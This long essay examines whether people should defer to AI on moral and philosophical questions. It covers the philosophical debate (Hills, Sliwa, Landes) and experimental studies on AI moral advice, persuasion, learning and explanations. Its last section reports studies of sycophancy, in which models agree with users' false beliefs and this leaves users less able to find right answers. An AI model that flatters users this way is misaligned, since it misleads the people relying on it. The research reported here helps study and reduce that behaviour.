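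Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly, and partly because acting well requires it. Kant described two shopkeepers who give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a person who gives the right change because somebody told him to. He may have good motives, but he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so she thinks his action also lacks moral worth.

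Hills thinks that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. A temperate person has one glass of wine and stops, but someone who cannot stop at one would be unwise to follow that example. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa later argued that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She also argued that Hills's list cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. For example, someone who has worked in a slaughterhouse may recognise cruelty that a person with better explanations would overlook.

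### Sliwa's defence of moral testimony

Sliwa's earlier paper, *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), defends deference by starting from moral advice that nobody finds odd. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. Susan, a schoolgirl, cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. The couple stand to gain from one answer, and Susan is inclined to excuse her friends, so they have good reason to ask someone less involved. A person may also ask because someone else is better at drawing a particular distinction, just as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a beginner misses. Sliwa argues that taking such advice often means believing a moral claim on another person's word, so if taking it is unobjectionable, there can be no general objection to moral testimony.

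According to Hills, someone who takes advice uses it to guide her own reflection, while someone who trusts testimony simply believes it. Sliwa replies that people often ask for advice because they want to stop reflecting, and that this can be wise because a bias could also distort any further thinking. Susan, for example, could ask an AI for its reasons, find a clever reply to each of them, and conclude that her friends were only joking.

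According to Sliwa, Eleanor's case seems odd because intelligent, well-informed people disagree about eating meat. If Eleanor had asked a different friend who was generally just as reliable, she might have come to believe the opposite. The owner of a painting that might be a Monet is in the same position when experts disagree, even though no moral question is involved. Other cases seem odd because of the motive, as when a woman takes her moral decisions to her mother so that she can blame her mother for the mistakes.

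Controversy about meat is a good reason not to defer to an actual chatbot on the subject. It can't be the problem in the imagined case, because the user knows that the AI is right about meat more often than the people who disagree with it. Her belief still seems to lack something, since she couldn't say whether the same conclusion applies to eggs. But refusing to hear the AI's answer would not have helped her. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues against Hills that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring it does not produce understanding. Sreenivasan's *A Plea for Moral Deference* also appeals to everyday advice, and Enoch's *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014) defends deference too.

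### When deferring prevents a serious wrong

Ron is angry with Tamara and would like to kill her, but he is not sure whether that is permissible. He asks his rabbi, who says that he must not, and Ron believes him. If Ron had relied on his own judgement, he might have killed her. Sliwa argues that what is badly wrong with Ron is his ignorance, not his reliance on the rabbi, and compares him to a severely colour-blind person, whom nobody criticises for asking others about colours.

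Hills can agree with Sliwa that Ron should ask, but they disagree about what he achieves by asking. On Hills's view, he does the right thing but gets no moral credit for it, and since he still does not understand why killing Tamara is wrong, he may need to ask again about burning down her house. Sliwa answers that if Ron asks because he wants to get it right, asking is itself a worthy act. She adds that he was ignorant before he consulted anyone, so testimony did not deprive him of anything. That seems correct about Ron, but less clearly so about Eleanor. Deferring deprives a person of understanding only if she would otherwise have gained it, and Eleanor was capable of thinking about the ethics of eating meat and might have come to understand the issue if she had not had a friend to ask.

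Ron is too strange to be much of a guide to ordinary life, so consider Susan again. Suppose she can consult an AI that, as in the earlier worked example, is right 90% of the time, while she is right 60% of the time. In 100 situations like hers, she would make 10 mistakes by deferring and 40 by thinking for herself. The 30 extra mistakes would mostly harm other people, such as a girl whose tormentors carry on or a friend whom Susan wrongly accuses. That is a lot of harm to others for the sake of Susan's moral development. She can also follow the advice today and try to understand it later, which gets the new girl out of trouble and does little to set back Susan's understanding.

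### What a good explanation could restore

The rabbi gives Ron a verdict without reasons, and most of the philosophical literature is about verdicts of that kind. A chatbot usually gives reasons too. How much those reasons help depends on which loss we mean.

A person who holds a view second-hand may be unable to explain it or apply it to anything new. An AI's explanation can do a lot about this. Sliwa points out that if I tell you an action is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn from me why it is wrong as well as that it is. Hills would reply that being able to repeat the reason is not the same as being able to use it, but an AI can help with that too. It can ask the user about eggs, wool and leather, let her answer first, and point out where her answers conflict. This is practice of the kind Hills thinks people need, though the user has to do it. (Whether people who consult AI really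 learn from it is an experimental question.)

A user who knows only the verdict may also fail to notice when it stops being true. Suppose that eating meat is wrong only because animals suffer, and a company starts growing meat from cells without harming any animal. She would refuse the new product, while a user who knows the reason could see that it no longer applies. But even a user who was given a reason can't tell from it what the AI left out. If pollution also counts against meat and the AI never mentioned it, she might approve of a painless farm that pollutes a river.

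The remaining loss is credit for the action. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, McGrath and Hills both argued in 2009 that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. A good explanation can restore some of this credit. If the user avoids chicken because of what chickens suffer, she is acting for the reason that makes the action right, whoever first pointed it out to her. People get credit for kindness they learned from their parents. One test is whether she would keep avoiding chicken if she forgot that the AI had ever mentioned it.

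An explanation cannot guarantee that the user will care about the conclusion, however. Hills describes Robert Howell's view that a person who accepts a moral claim on testimony may lack both the feelings and the motives that normally go with it. Hills replies that someone who "just sees" that helping the needy is right can be equally unmoved. An explanation also cannot give the user credit for working out the conclusion, because she did not do so. Sliwa finds it odd to worry much about credit. If a poor swimmer saves a drowning child by calling to a friend to jump in, nobody asks whether the swimmer deserves full credit.

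### Newcomb's problem

Most of this also applies to philosophy outside ethics. Suppose a user knows that an AI is reliable about decision theory, and suppose the AI is right to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem because that has the higher expected value. If she knows only the recommendation, she may keep taking one box when she shouldn't. If the predictor is right only half the time, taking one box yields $500,000 on average and taking both yields $501,000, so the same reasoning favours taking both. She would have seen this if she had worked through the AI's calculation.

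The concern about moral credit does not carry over from eating meat to Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes wrongs nobody, and $1 million is worth just as much to a contestant who doesn't know why she won it. So deference about meat probably seems *morally* troubling because of its connection with acting well, while the lack of understanding is a more general fault. Hills notes that people have similar doubts about relying on others' word in aesthetics.

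McGrath also gives examples of non-moral deference that seem odd, such as asking someone else about simple arithmetic, or asking about the weather when both people are looking out of the same window. They are odd because the person could easily find the answer herself. Newcomb's problem is harder, but a user who could follow both arguments and asks only for the verdict is open to the same complaint. Kant makes a similar complaint about people who let a book do their understanding for them.

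### Machines that inspire

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply these ideas to artificial moral advisors, AI systems meant to make their users morally better. They distinguish two ways of learning from someone. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point out of the window so that she sees the rain herself. In their terms, an authority machine tells the user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An inspiration machine might ask the user why she would choose the pizza, or identify the principle behind her answer, and let her decide.

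They prefer inspiration partly because they think, like Hills, that deference spreads little understanding and gives people no practice in virtue. They also cite Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. Someone who always defers benefits from other people's thinking without contributing any, and if nobody questions the authorities, the community will follow them when they are wrong. The argument seems stronger for AI than for priests or parents, since millions of people may consult the same model and receive the same mistaken answer.

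Philosophers have proposed several designs for such advisors. An exhaustive advisor makes the moral decisions and the user follows them. An auxiliary advisor starts from the user's own values, tells her what they imply and warns her when something may be impairing her judgement. Landes and colleagues object that it gives her no reason to question those values, so it works well only for people who already have good ones. They favour the Socratic advisor that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, which supplies facts, points out contradictions and unclear concepts, and keeps asking her why she thinks what she does.

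A remark can prompt a discovery even when its source is unreliable. For example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up her statistics, and one day the joke leads her to find a real mistake in her paper. Landes and colleagues infer that an AI can show people moral truths without believing anything or being an expert. That is true, but Sonja could check her statistics, and on most days the joke would have sent her looking for a mistake that wasn't there. A user with a moral question has to tell good suggestions from bad ones using the same judgement that the AI is meant to improve.

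Questions can also steer people. Landes and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which conveys a verdict as clearly as a statement would. A user led to a view by a series of such questions might think she had worked it out alone. Landes and colleagues also admit practical difficulties. Moral thinking is tiring, users have to take the output seriously without treating it as a ruling, and people generally expect an assistant to make their lives easier. Their case is theoretical, and they did not test an advisor on anyone.

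Another of Sliwa's examples shows the limits of the proposal. Sam is standing by a lake in an expensive new suit while a child drowns, and he phones a friend because he can't decide whether to go in. He needs the friend to tell him to save the child, rather than ask him to clarify his terms. Landes and colleagues say explicitly that they want to make people better moral agents, which they distinguish from getting people to do the right thing. Their preference for inspiration makes sense given that aim. But someone whose main concern is to avoid wronging others could reasonably want an authority machine for urgent decisions, provided it was reliable.

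### Is the point of philosophy its results?

Landes and colleagues are concerned with ordinary users. In August 2026, professional philosophers on the blog Leiter Reports had a similar argument about their own work. It began when Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, attacked the idea that philosophers aim to accumulate important truths, so it doesn't matter how they get them. Defenders of this idea often say that nobody would care how a cure for cancer was discovered as long as it worked.

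Kaufman's main objection is that the pile will never exist, because philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia and refuted theories keep coming back. He thinks philosophy is much more like literature than science, so it matters whose ideas they are and how they are expressed. He says that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings, and that AI systems lack them. He also considers conversation with colleagues essential to the work, and deplores philosophers who would rather sit alone with a chatbot. Several commenters complained that he was caricaturing opponents he did not name. Kaufman said he had included names and links, but the blog's editor had asked him to remove them.

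David Wallace replied that the evidence of endless disagreement is a selection effect. Philosophers used to ask whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Once people made lasting progress on such questions, the questions moved into the sciences, and "philosophy" came to mean the ones that were left. He also doubted that the rejection of chattel slavery could be excluded as an example of progress. Someone answered that a moral consensus can reverse, but that objection does not apply to the example of atoms. Kaufman later said that he believes in philosophical progress, but not the sort that many philosophers imagine.

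Other commenters argued that philosophy accumulates more modest kinds of knowledge. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers learn which arguments fail and why, even if they never learn which theory is true, and that AI should excel at trying one objection after another. Another commenter pointed to small truths, such as that one view has an unexpected consequence or is incompatible with another. This commenter argued to Kaufman that if there are no philosophical truths, even small ones, it is unclear why philosophy is worth doing, except as a game like chess, and that if there are some, a sufficiently good AI should help to find them.

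A commenter named Mitchell-Yellin had already made a reply that the dilemma does not account for. Even if philosophers are after truths, grasping them through one's own work may be valuable to the person who does it, and that value may outweigh any gain in efficiency. Wallace used Daniel Dennett's book *Elbow Room* as an example. If the book's value lies mostly in its effect on readers, then AI could do philosophy by producing texts as good, which Wallace thinks it cannot do yet and probably will not do soon. If the book's value lies mostly in the process by which Dennett came to write it, AI cannot do philosophy. Mitchell-Yellin answered that a book can be valuable to its author for one reason and to its readers for another, so people who seem to disagree about where its value lies may be answering different questions.

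This last point seems right, and it weakens both sides. Centuries of disagreement may show that philosophers are bad at reaching agreement, but they don't show that the activity is what matters. Those who care about results have to say who will understand them. A complete map of the arguments about free will would be of little use if everyone took the AI's word for what was on it. Kaufman was writing about research, where a philosopher can usually spend another year on a problem. The girl Susan's friends are picking on cannot wait that long, and she isn't helped by the value the inquiry has for Susan.

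## Do people who consult AI defer to it or reason with it?

A Socratic adviser can improve its users only if they think about what it tells them, but they might just glance at its advice, notice nothing alarming and adopt it. Ethan Landes, one of the philosophers who proposed inspiration machines, has since tested what people do with moral advice from AI. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the UK, all using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

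Experiments on this question change one feature of the advice to see whether its influence changes. People who adopt a verdict because they think the source is reliable should change their views more when they trust the source more, and people who are convinced by the reasons should change their views less when no reasons are given.

The dilemmas came from everyday life. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

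### Does it matter who gives the advice?

In one experiment, 189 people considered six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some participants read only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. GPT-4o generated all of the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT-4o or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

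Landes and colleagues describe the two advisers as equally persuasive, but this experiment was too small to establish that. Given the margin of error, the advice could have been about 9 points more influential under one label or 13 points more influential under the other. The claim has better support from Wolff's doctoral dissertation, in which four studies of moral decisions showed no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers.

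Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a bias against AI. Participants were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. But they had to guess the author, and some may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the judgement.

### Does the adviser's record matter?

In a second experiment, 490 participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma and then tried a system called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. All participants then returned to the original dilemma and read the sensible advice from the first experiment, now attributed to AdviceAI.

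The table gives the average change in people's answers, calculated from the coefficients that Landes and colleagues report.

| AdviceAI's earlier advice | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |

Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet the useless version's record did not significantly reduce its influence. If participants deferred to sources because they judged them reliable, they should have discounted an adviser that had just recommended potted plants.

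Ratings of the useless version rose to about 1 after people had read the sensible advice, which may have repaired some of the damage. They were still 30 points below ratings of the useful version. The size of the changes is weak evidence about moral advice in general, since the researchers used only two dilemmas and chose them because the advice had worked on them before.

### Do the reasons matter?

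These results could mean that people were judging the advice on its merits, since even a poor adviser can give a good reason. Landes and colleagues therefore varied the reasons in a third experiment, with 663 participants. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. One group read this recommendation with the usual reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades. Another read it without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. A third read it with absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels.

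People who read a recommendation without reasons still moved 6.9 points towards it. The reported averages imply that people who read good reasons moved about 10 points, but the difference was not significant. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide case by case, deferring to an answer if it seems good enough and rejecting it if something is obviously wrong.

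Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, similarly found that 1,269 participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. This held whether they believed the adviser was a chatbot or a person, so the pattern may have little to do with AI. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. That could help explain why selfish advice had more effect on the laptop question, although people's first answers leaned towards altruism, which left more room to move towards selfishness.

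The evidence that AI advice can sway people without good reasons is stronger than the evidence that people ignore good reasons when they get them. Landes and colleagues report no test of whether the effects with and without reasons are equivalent, so good reasons may have added a little. The dilemmas were also very simple. Anyone who reads "sell it for more money" can supply the reason herself, and she may change her answer because she has thought about the $100 again rather than because AdviceAI recommended it. A harder problem, such as Newcomb's problem, would be a better test, because few people who don't know the dominance argument would think of it just because an AI told them to take both boxes.

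### Does visible reasoning make people defer?

Many AI models now generate intermediate steps before their final answer, and some products display these steps, or a summary of them, as the model's "thinking". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) that this display can encourage deference. They draw on theory and earlier research and report no experiment of their own.

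Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like something that thinks, and therefore like something a person could defer to. But we would not ask just anyone to calculate a drug dosage. To defer to the system, a user must also believe that it knows more or reasons better than she does. They therefore state that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

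They also cite research suggesting that an apparent explanation can make people trust an AI even when the explanation's content is random. The AdviceAI results only partly fit this, because good reasons raised participants' ratings of AdviceAI's trustworthiness but did not significantly increase its influence on their answers.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This conclusion seems too strong for moral and philosophical questions. Participants who read the reasons about squirrels rejected the recommendation, while participants who saw no reasons moved towards it. Seeing the reasons gave people a chance to notice bad advice. The paper's warning applies better to a doctor who assumes that the steps a diagnostic system displays show how it reached its answer, since they may not do so accurately.

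### Chatbots that follow a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots they had built on GPT-4o, rather than just read a few sentences of advice. One chatbot followed utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their consequences for overall well-being. The other followed deontological principles, which forbid some acts even when they would do more good than harm.

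Lyu and colleagues scored utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so utilitarianism favors the act and deontology rejects it. In the other ten, the act would not do more good than harm, so both theories reject it. Suppose a participant rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas where the theories agree and in 4 of the 10 where they conflict. Under the standard formulas for this method, her utilitarian score is the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Her deontological score is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which estimates how often she rejects harm when consequences don't settle her answer.

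In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Each group moved toward the view of its chatbot, which was either deontological or utilitarian. The table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

| | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
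| Utilitarian score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The changes lasted for two weeks, though they shrank. Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalised the chatbots' arguments. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered their previous answers or wanted to be consistent with them. New dilemmas would have better tested whether they had absorbed a principle they could apply. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but repeating the dilemmas cannot explain why the two groups' answers diverged.

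A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who answered without a chatbot. People who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology than this group, and people who used the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism. Participants then considered 11 proposed policies, on subjects from abortion to gun control. Those with higher deontology scores were less willing to vote for each of them, including firearm restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues think such people prefer to keep existing policies to avoid the risk of doing wrong. This policy result is weaker evidence than the direct comparison between groups, because it assumes that nothing else about the participants affected both their scores and their policy views.

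The experiments don't show whether participants deferred to the chatbots or found their arguments convincing. The chatbots used the same underlying model, and participants were randomly assigned to one set of principles or the other. Where the two theories conflict, at most one chatbot can have moved people towards the right answer. So if a long conversation changes a user's moral views, whether through deference or argument, the change alone gives her little reason to think they have improved.

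### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, a human or an AI argued for a stance on UK policy, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The AIs included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders had strong incentives, and most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

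| Human persuaders | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

In a fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence more than an unrelated conversation did, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

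Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so these results don't come from deference to AI as such. The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

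The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed unable to recognise false claims, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

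Extra claims mattered here, although reasons made very little difference to the laptop question, and there are two possible explanations. People already know what can be said for keeping a promise or taking more money, but they may not know the facts about a particular policy. They may also take a large number of points as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. If the second is right, someone who thinks the evidence has convinced her may be deferring to the number of claims.

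At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference in donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments did not test that.

None of this shows that AI makes people's opinions more accurate. The AI argued for stances that the elite debaters had picked because they expected to defend them persuasively, and there was no agreed right answer about the policies. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, other researchers have used AI to talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them. Whether people's opinions become more accurate depends on which side the AI takes, and a listener who can't recognise false claims has no protection if it takes the wrong one.

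### What people can do without the AI

Learning is easier to study than persuasion because researchers can use questions with known answers. A person may get more answers right while the AI is available and still learn less than she would have alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with GPT-5, a model from 2025. Participants practised on a set of problems with or without the AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

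People with the AI did better during practice, which is unsurprising because the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems. The table shows the share of problems people solved afterwards without help.

| Task | Practised with GPT-5 | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% |

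The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants. In the improved design, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap fell to 6 points but was still statistically significant.

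People who had used the AI also tended to give up more often. In the first fractions experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The difference in the improved fractions experiment was small and could have been due to chance. Participants knew that wrong answers would not affect their pay, so people with more at stake might persist longer.

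How people used the AI seems to matter. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who had access to it but didn't use it solved the most, 89%. This suggests that more able or more motivated people were less inclined to ask for answers.

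Randomly assigning people to different kinds of help would avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues describe such an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students practised mathematics. Students who practised with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked unaided, but a version that guided them through the problems partly prevented this harm.

### Why the results on learning differ

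*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two other studies with opposite results on whether AI harms learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both studies, people who used AI to help them understand the material did better than people who had it do the work, though participants had again chosen how to use it.

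*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm. Participants first worked on a task with or without AI, then answered questions about it without help. Some of the benefit of having used AI carried over, including a modest benefit for people with less education. The questions came straight after the task, so the result doesn't show that anyone gained a lasting skill.

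Evidence from schools covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT, students did worse on mathematical word problems in supervised tests, where they could not use AI, but appeared to do better in unsupervised work. We would expect this if students were getting answers from AI without learning the method. However, students were not randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, and other changes in those years may have contributed.

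Looking something up is a more realistic alternative to AI than working without help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches did. But people can learn political facts without working through an argument.

The mixed results make sense if AI helps people who use it to understand something and harms people who use it to avoid the effort. This would also fit Hills's view that people acquire moral understanding mostly through practice. A user gets some practice by asking why the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem might fail and trying to answer before reading the reply, but none by asking for the solution and moving on.

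### Do people know how much they have learned?

People seem to be poor judges of how AI influences their opinions, which makes it hard for them to correct for that influence. In a 2023 experiment with 767 participants, described in bidt's *chatgpt and the influence on moral judgement*, Krügel and colleagues tested whether moral advice from ChatGPT affected people's judgements. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants said the advice had not influenced them, although their answers tended to agree with it. In the third AdviceAI experiment, people who had read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but they did not change their answers significantly more than people who had read none.

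The feeling of having learned something is not a good guide either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that one had learned a lot, so someone could leave such a conversation more misinformed and more satisfied with how much she had learned.

People can also fail to notice real progress. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment as Contractor and Reyes, found that AI access improved students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. This result doesn't support the idea that AI always makes people overestimate their understanding. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of their immediate gain may not reflect learning.

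A more direct method is to ask people to predict their score. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants practised fractions, some of them with an AI assistant. They then predicted how many of six problems they would solve without AI, and took the test. Comparing predictions with results distinguishes people who have learned little and know it from people who wrongly think they have mastered the subject. The second group is at greater risk, because they see no reason to practise further or check their answers.

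Researchers could use the same method for philosophy, even though Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer. A week after participants consulted an AI, researchers could ask them to explain the argument they had rejected, or to work out what changes if the predictor is right only half the time. Some answers to these questions are better than others, whichever choice is correct. None of the experiments above included such a test. Those on moral dilemmas recorded which option people favoured, and those on learning used subjects such as fractions and programming. The longest follow-up, at ten months, measured whether people still agreed with a policy, not whether they could explain why.

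## How should a philosophical answer from an AI be checked and used?

Suppose a user is about to ask an AI about Newcomb's problem, and it will again recommend taking one box. She could check the answer as follows:

1. Write down her own view and her reasons for it.
2. Ask the AI for the best case on each side, without revealing her view.
3. Restate each argument as premises and a conclusion.
4. Find the premise that opponents reject.
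5. Try that premise on an altered case.
6. Consult a source that does not share the AI's training.
7. Record which parts of the answer she has verified, which she has merely followed and which she has taken on trust.

None of the experiments described so far tested this whole procedure. Some steps have experimental support, but mostly from questions with known answers.

### Answering before the AI does

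The user might write, "Take both, because the money is already there or it isn't." The note records an opinion she formed without the AI. If the AI's answer then differs from hers, she knows where to look hardest for a mistake.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested 130 people to see whether it helps to answer alone before consulting AI. They used two puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. One was the Monty Hall puzzle. In the other, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. (It is 5 cents, but many people say 10.) People without AI got 33% of the answers right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who answered alone before getting the same help got 67%.

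ChatGPT's replies were always correct, however, and people who had answered first asked for about twice as many of them. Their higher scores may come from asking more often rather than from thinking harder about the replies. If ChatGPT had often been wrong, asking more often could have lowered their scores.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task closer to philosophy. They asked 393 people to write an essay defending a decision about a local dispute, using documents that conflicted and were not all trustworthy. People had 10 or 30 minutes and could consult GPT-4o during different parts of that time. The table shows average essay scores, which mainly reflect the number of valid arguments.

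| When people could use the AI | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Final third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Starting with the AI helped people who were short of time. People with 30 minutes tended to do better if they started alone, although no pairwise difference between these groups was statistically significant. People who got the AI late also wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. A user with half an hour for Newcomb's problem should probably spend most of it working alone before opening the chatbot.

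### Why a fuller explanation may not help

Explanations seem to make people accept advice more readily without helping them recognise bad advice, so asking the AI to explain its answer in more detail may not be an adequate check, even though it would be less work. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without an explanation and 38% with one, which is not a significant difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

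*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. In Newcomb's problem, redoing the AI's multiplication is easier than setting up the calculation. But deciding whether a rational person should count what a choice merely indicates, rather than causes, is about as hard with the AI's explanation as without it.

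Researchers have had more success with "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they can accept an answer, for example by making them commit to their own judgement first. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, and users often find the most effective versions frustrating. These interventions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three of them failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

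In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Paying people to be right doesn't solve this problem. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes their experiment with 450 people, half of whom could earn 20-cent bonuses and learned at once whether each answer was right. The bonuses and feedback changed how well people did overall, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate.

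### Asking for both sides

The user should ask, "What is the strongest argument for taking one box, and what is the strongest for taking both?" rather than "I think you should take both. Am I right?"

The wording of a prompt affects how sycophantic the answer is. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, especially if the statements sounded certain or were in the first person. TechRadar's *Chatbots respond not just to what you ask* reports that the researchers tested 440 prompt variants on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found a 24% difference in sycophancy between opinions and neutral questions. Turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with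 false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when a user stated them as opinions, and that claiming to be an expert made little difference.

Sycophancy can also stop people from finding the right answer. The Dewey Labs newsletter *Why does AI always agree with you* describes an experiment by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths in which 557 people worked on a reasoning task with different AI assistants. Of those with an unbiased assistant, 29.5% found the answer, compared with 5.9% of those with a sycophantic one. People using standard ChatGPT did no better than those using the deliberately sycophantic assistant.

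Some direct evidence also supports asking about both sides. *SWAY* (2026) reports that measured sycophancy fell almost to zero when models had to consider both the user's assumption and its opposite before answering. One model overcorrected and became biased against the user's assumption.

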